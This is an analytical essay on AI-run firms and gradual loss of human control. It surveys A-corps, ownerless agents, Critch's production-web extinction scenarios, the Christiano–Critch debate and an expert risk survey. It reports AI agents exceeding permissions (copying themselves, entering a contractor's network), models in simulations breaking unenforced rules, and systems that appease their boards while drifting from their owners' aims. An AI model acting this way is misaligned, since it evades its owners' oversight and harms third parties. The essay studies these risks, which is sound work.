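Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for these companies with lax rules. The Cayman Islands already doesn't require any director to be a natural person. They also mention a reading of Delaware law that would let a company's charter eliminate the board. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reads American law more strictly and thinks it probably prohibits companies without human managers. He thinks the most likely loophole is the limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form. A person could set one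 up, bind it to follow a program's instructions, and then withdraw. A widely used model law would normally dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members, but Fagan notes that this rule isn't mandatory.

### Whether board oversight will erode

Fagan worries less than most writers about the loss of human oversight and expects much of that oversight to become redundant. He points out that nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's sums by hand. If software becomes better than human specialists at preparing taxes, directors could fulfil their duty by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. He thinks managers should be free to rely on subordinates, "whether human or algorithmic", as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence.

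Comparing the billing agent to a calculator assumes that the agent is reliable, which the firm would have to prove. A calculator performs a known operation, and anyone can check its answer. The billing agent could be more accurate than the old clerk on ordinary invoices and still adopt a wrong revenue rule that affects every invoice. To know that the agent is still better, the firm has to keep comparing its work with something reliable, especially after updates. Fagan's argument works best for tasks whose answers are easy to check. He accepts that human oversight remains essential where people are still competitive with machines, including at monitoring.

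Most of Fagan's paper concerns AI agents with no identifiable owner. A firm's AI purchasing agent might create another agent on a rented server, and the new agent might keep trading after the firm has forgotten about it. If someone can trace the new agent to the firm, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that the owner of a thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, as a cow's owner owns its calf. If nobody can trace it, the first person to gain control of it would become its owner. If nobody has enough incentive to take control, the government could pay a bounty.

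This would put somebody in charge of the agent and make its income taxable. It wouldn't necessarily compensate a supplier the agent had already cheated, and few people will want to claim an agent if they also have to take on its debts. Fagan expects existing rules to keep the pump manufacturer responsible for its known agents.

### A-corps

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from the difficulty of telling which agent did what. In their opening example, a household's AI assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

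Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a valid signature. The AI manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry could list these permissions so that trading partners could check them in real time. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. They want the law eventually to require AI agents to act in public only through A-corps, and to require businesses to check their credentials.

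With such a registry, the casting supplier's software would have detected the purchasing agent's $5,000 spending limit, and the $90 million deal would have failed immediately. The registry seems the most useful part of the proposal. It doesn't require AI systems to run companies, since an ordinary manufacturer could publish its agents' limits while its board stays in charge.

Arbel and colleagues make the more radical claim that the law should give AI systems incentives of their own. They argue that owners can't watch everything their agents do, so penalizing owners won't prevent all harm. But an AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a competent system will avoid breaking the law if its A-corp would lose those resources as a result. A-corps that control their agents badly will go bankrupt.

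Simulations only partly support this. Claude Fable 5 broke only the rules that nobody enforced, as one would expect if penalties work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena despite its fines, so penalties must be large enough to deter violations, and enforcement must be reliable. And bankruptcy removes a bad A-corp only after its creditors have lost money.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners because, they argue, punishing people for harm they couldn't in practice have prevented doesn't deter anyone. But Armour and Eidenmüller's case for strict liability suggests that an owner who can't prevent a particular mistake can still decide how many agents to run and what to let them do. If the owner pays for all the harm, he has a reason to run fewer of them. Under limited liability, he risks only what he has invested, although courts could make him pay more if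 he had deliberately kept the company short of money or used it for fraud.

Arbel and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that they treat AI systems like people. They reply that their argument needs only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings. Another is that a system might behave well until it has gathered enough resources to do harm. They respond that A-corps would make those resources visible to legal authorities, who could confiscate them, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a dangerous one.

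They also consider whether A-corps might gradually take control of the economy away from people. They argue that AI will produce a growing share of wealth in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People would keep the vote and could bar AI from critical sectors. Those remedies work only if governments can still afford to restrict the companies that produce much of their tax revenue.

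## What could follow if most firms did this

In nearly every example so far, the pump manufacturer has automated alone, and people at other firms have acted as a check on it. A sales clerk at the seal supplier might call about an order ten times the usual size, and someone at the bank might question a payment to a new account. If those firms hand their operations to AI systems too, the pump manufacturer loses these outside checks as well as its own. Some researchers think people could lose control of an economy of such firms without any single firm deciding to give up control.

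### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls such an economy the production web. Critch, an AI researcher, wrote several short stories about it, and all of them end in human extinction. The first goes like this:

1. Management software spreads. It reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
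2. Automated firms trade with one another. They answer faster and close more deals than firms run by people. Together with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
3. Records stop informing outsiders. Waiting for banks wastes time, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail and learn little from audits.
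4. Boards can't tell whom the firms serve. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily prove harm in court, but the directors no longer know whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
5. People finally realise that the firms' goals conflict with their own survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

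Grey and Segerie retell the story with more everyday detail. In their version, companies automate purchasing, then scheduling, then shipping, then customer service, each time to save money, and none of them plans to automate fully. A chief executive who insists on human approval watches her competitors close deals in minutes while her company takes hours, and her shareholders revolt. The public doesn't resist, because houses and food get cheaper and most of those who lose their jobs receive generous severance or find gig work that an algorithm assigns.

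Automated firms might come to trade mainly with each other. Suppose a steel company's purchasing system asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Suppliers with automated sales reply in seconds, and the others take hours or days. Within months the steel company buys only from automated suppliers, because delays cost money.

The strength of this preference would depend on how much a delay costs the buyer. Suppose a seal supplier with human sales staff charges $87.30 per seal and takes four hours to reply, while an automated one charges $90 and replies in two seconds. On an order of 50 seals, waiting saves $135. The pump takes three weeks to build, so a purchasing agent that minimises total cost should usually wait. An agent that takes the first acceptable quote would move all its orders to the automated supplier. The clustering could therefore come from a careless instruction as easily as from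 real efficiency, and a firm could correct the instruction.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a forerunner of this idea in 2016. By Critch's account, Alexander's "ascended economy" is a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard human values. In the smallest version, a mining company might sell iron to a robot maker, which uses it to build mining robots and sells them back to the mining company. Both companies could report rising sales every year without making anything a person uses.

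### Different routes to the same result

Critch then changes the details. In one version, coding assistants replace the engineers first, and other software later replaces the managers. In another, the automated firms keep using banks, and the banks automate themselves to handle the traffic. Regulators demand detailed spending reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose influence.

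The fastest version takes little more than a year and involves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that hold money and make contracts under rules written in code. They first broker deals between human companies by email, and later build free houses for so many people that hardly anyone wants to stop them.

Critch tells several versices because he thinks the order of events and the identity of the actors matter little. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if one person wanders off and has to catch up, or if different people lead at different times. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. It favours faster production whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or automated rivals replace them.

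Another of his examples concerns human approval. Two countries each promise to destroy the other if attacked, and rely on software to detect an attack. In one version the software retaliates by itself, and in the other a team of people gives the order. When one country's software malfunctions and reports an attack, both versions end in war. The team doesn't prevent it because they have instructions to retaliate and no information except what comes from the software.

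A scenario is more likely than it looks if each step can happen in several ways. Suppose four independent events must all happen, each with a 50 percent chance. The chance of all four is about 6 percent. If each event could come about in three independent ways, each with a 50 percent chance, then each event has an 87.5 percent chance, and the chance of all four is about 59 percent. But Critch's versions of the scenario all assume that slower firms lose out, regulators can't keep up, and the systems' goals differ from what people want. If any of these assumptions is false, every version fails.

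Competition doesn't always lower standards. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market first but rarely do so by cutting safety. Regulators reject drugs that lack extensive tests, companies that cut corners face huge liability, and doctors and patients prefer proven medicines. Critch himself cites research on races to the top, and he supports using competition among regulators to develop better rules for AI.

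AI in purchasing and accounting only partly fits Grey and Segerie's view that AI lacks most of the safeguards that keep drugs safe. No regulator tests an AI purchasing agent before a firm switches it on, but public companies must keep internal controls, and firms generally have to honour the contracts their agents make.

### Which premises have evidence

The production web combines claims of very different quality. The ratings below draw on the tests, incidents and customer accounts from earlier sections.

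| Premise | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can join AI tools across departments | Evidence today | Vendors sell the parts, though most known customers still have people decide |
| People check less as the volume grows | Evidence today | Code reviewers did so over months, and testers over a single session |
| Firms that keep human approval lose business | Extrapolation | Plausible for software and urgent quotes, doubtful where customers value reliability |
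| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Extrapolation | Agents can already call other firms' agents, but most contracts are still written for people |
| Records stop informing outsiders | Extrapolation | Agents' logs have gaps, but auditors can still use bank statements and stock counts |
| Boards can't tell whom the firm serves | Extrapolation | In simulations, good cash figures hid a collapse in customers |
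| The automated firms need nothing from outside | Speculation | This would take robots that can mine, build and repair almost everything |
| Governments can't stop them | Speculation | Governments today can close companies and seize their property |
| The firms use up what people need to live | Speculation | The systems would have to value production above their owners' lives |

An auditor's best evidence comes from outside the firm's own software. If the pump manufacturer and its suppliers stopped using banks, its auditor would lose the bank statement, which currently lets her check every payment. Many digital currencies keep a public list of all transfers, but it typically shows only account codes and amounts, not who owns the accounts or what they bought. From such a list, she could confirm that $4,500 had moved, but not that it had paid for seals.

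The table also separates losing oversight from humans dying out. Only the last three premises are speculation, and humans could lose oversight of production and finance without any of them being true. Most boards could stop understanding what their companies do, and the economy could stay that way for decades, with cheap goods and occasional expensive failures.

### Would the profits still reach the owners?

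In the comments below the post, Critch and several other researchers argued about the step from automated firms to firms that nobody controls. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, asked what happens to the owners' money. A firm whose AI systems do what its owners want would also automate fully, trade at machine speed and invest as efficiently as its rivals, and its owners could then use the proceeds as they wished. If the owners in the story end up with nothing, Christiano argued, their AI systems must be badly aligned, meaning they don't do what the owners want, and competition alone can't explain the danger.

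Critch replied with a story about a board and its AI chief executive. At first, the board meets regularly with the system to correct its aims. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board would like the others to stop doing the same, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law makes agreements between competitors harder. Each company moves a little further from what its owners want, even though no system disobeys an order.

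Christiano didn't accept that these systems were aligned. He wrote that a system which keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment research tries to solve. An aligned system would return the owners' money when they asked for it, however fast it had been working in the meantime.

He also thought that serving people costs a firm too little for competition to punish it much. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their returns and one group reinvests 95 percent, spending the rest on themselves. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano estimated, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

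10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The group keeps 69 percent of its original share and is nearly 7,000 times richer. But this depends on reinvesting almost everything. Owners who reinvested only 25 percent would be about ten times richer and hold a thousandth of their original share. They would live well but have almost no say in what the economy produced.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that governments would step in. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, over much less than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, he thought, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Critch worried that each change would be too small to get governments to negotiate. He estimated a chance of 10 percent or more that, this century, competing cultures will give up control of their technology in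 this way until humanity dies out. He said this personal estimate had fallen over the previous three years.

The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano mostly treated alignment as something a system has or lacks, while Critch treated it as a matter of degree. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The pump manufacturer's system records a million transactions in two years, so tiny deviations could matter if each built on the last. Most don't. If the system orders two seals too many, its next order is unaffected or slightly smaller. Deviations build up when the system changes its own limits, or when a vendor trains the next model on the current one's decisions.

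Christiano seems right that the story needs systems that fail their owners in some way. A half-day board meeting each month would also take only about 2 percent of working time, and the agents can keep working during it. Critch's better point is that firms under pressure may accept systems that are only roughly aligned, because these look fine in every report the board receives. Christiano agreed that people would be reasonably happy with such systems in many uses, and that commercial incentives might therefore not make them safe. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether better AI systems or better agreements between firms and governments would do more to prevent this.

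But serving the owners may not be enough for everyone else. Another commenter noted that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives. People who own no shares have no claim on the proceeds.

### When institutions no longer need people's work

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose that reason to treat people well, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

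*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of expert opinion, summarises the argument in similar terms. Power is spread widely today because economies, states and cultures can't function without human labour, thought and consent. People can therefore check those in power by withholding their work, buying elsewhere or voting, and AI may weaken each of these checks.

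At the pump manufacturer, the three finance staff have some power that isn't in their contracts. If they all walk out, the firm stops paying its suppliers, who soon stop delivering, so management has to listen when the staff complain about their workload or a payment that looks wrong. Once agents make the payments, the staff can still complain, but the firm can ignore them for months. The owners gain from this change, which happens without the system ever disobeying them.

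Something similar could happen to a government. If most of its revenue comes from taxing wages, it needs people to have jobs and the skills to do them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. They expect the effects to reinforce each other, because companies with more money can influence public opinion and laws, which can then favour those companies.

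Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Several of them have governments that depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little attention. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So institutions that people built while they still had bargaining power can outlast the need for human work, at least for some decades.

Institutions also look after people for reasons other than needing their labor. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, largely because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less if AI systems shape the news and draft the laws. That is possible, but there is much less evidence for it than for AI taking over bookkeeping.

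The argument is also weaker as long as some essential work still needs people. If agents do everything at the pump manufacturer except count deliveries, the warehouse clerk who counts them can stop the whole firm by staying at home, which gives him more bargaining power than before. The argument requires AI and robots to replace nearly everyone, including workers like him.

### The case that firms will keep control

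In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its economic effects will take decades. New methods may appear quickly, but firms then have to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them.

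They also think firms have commercial reasons to keep control. A purchasing agent that orders unneeded seals or invents payments costs its owner money, so using poorly controlled AI will often make no business sense. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes auditing, monitoring, limiting access and setting automatic cut-offs as well as approving individual actions. The pump manufacturer's daily spending limits and random checks and StrongDM's automated testing all fit this description.

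The history of self-driving cars supports the view that companies have a business incentive to keep control of their technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving division two years later. Cruise lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, became the leading robotaxi company in the United States.

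A car that hits someone makes the news the same day, so the company behind it has a commercial incentive to prevent crashes. That incentive is weaker when the damage is rare, slow or borne by someone else, as it can be when a firm stops requiring human approval. In the Business Arena simulation, fines barely reduced the most profitable agent's gains. Commercial incentives should therefore protect firms well against agents that lose money, but less well against agents that make money in ways their owners wouldn't approve of.

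The evidence on how fast firms will hand over operations is mixed. SAP's customers are moving roughly as cautiously as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Anthropic has handed research work to Claude much faster, but AI companies are a poor guide to how fast a pump manufacturer will change.

Slow adoption would help, though it wouldn't refute Critch, who asks his readers not to focus on speed. Insurers, auditors and courts learn from failures, and they need time between one failure and the next. If the pump manufacturer takes twenty years to automate its six steps, it can study what went wrong at other firms before each one. If it takes two years, it will probably automate all six before the first auditor has finished a report on an automated firm.

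Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly with Kulveit and colleagues about whether people will remain necessary. If controlling AI becomes a large and skilled occupation, the people who do it can refuse to work, just as the finance staff can now. That would preserve much of their bargaining power, but only if firms pay for the work even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### How 272 experts rated the loss of human agency

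Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Nearly half of the panel claimed expertise in this risk, but the panel rated five others as most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Loss of agency and autonomy was also not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern.

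The experts also estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put every risk at 5 percent or more, and five of them above 10 percent. Loss of human agency was not among those five, so its estimate lies between about 5 and 10 percent, which is still very high for such a catastrophe.

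These numbers are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The low ranking of lost agency may also be misleading. The study splits the production web among several categories, including competition between AI developers (which ranks near the top), power centralisation, and AI agents that collude or set off cascades of failures. An expert who found Critch's story convincing could have put most of its danger under any of these. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their severity scale may suit sudden security failures better than gradual social and economic change, because experts can picture a million deaths from a weapon more easily than from a slow loss of control.

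The experts judged manufacturing less vulnerable than most other sectors. It shares a category with farming, mining and construction, which typically scored 2 or 3 out of 5, while information, finance and national security scored highest. Saeri and colleagues link the lower scores to how little these industries use AI so far. A pump manufacturer that joins all its tools would no longer be a light user of AI. Its payments also already depend on a bank, which belongs to one of the most vulnerable sectors.
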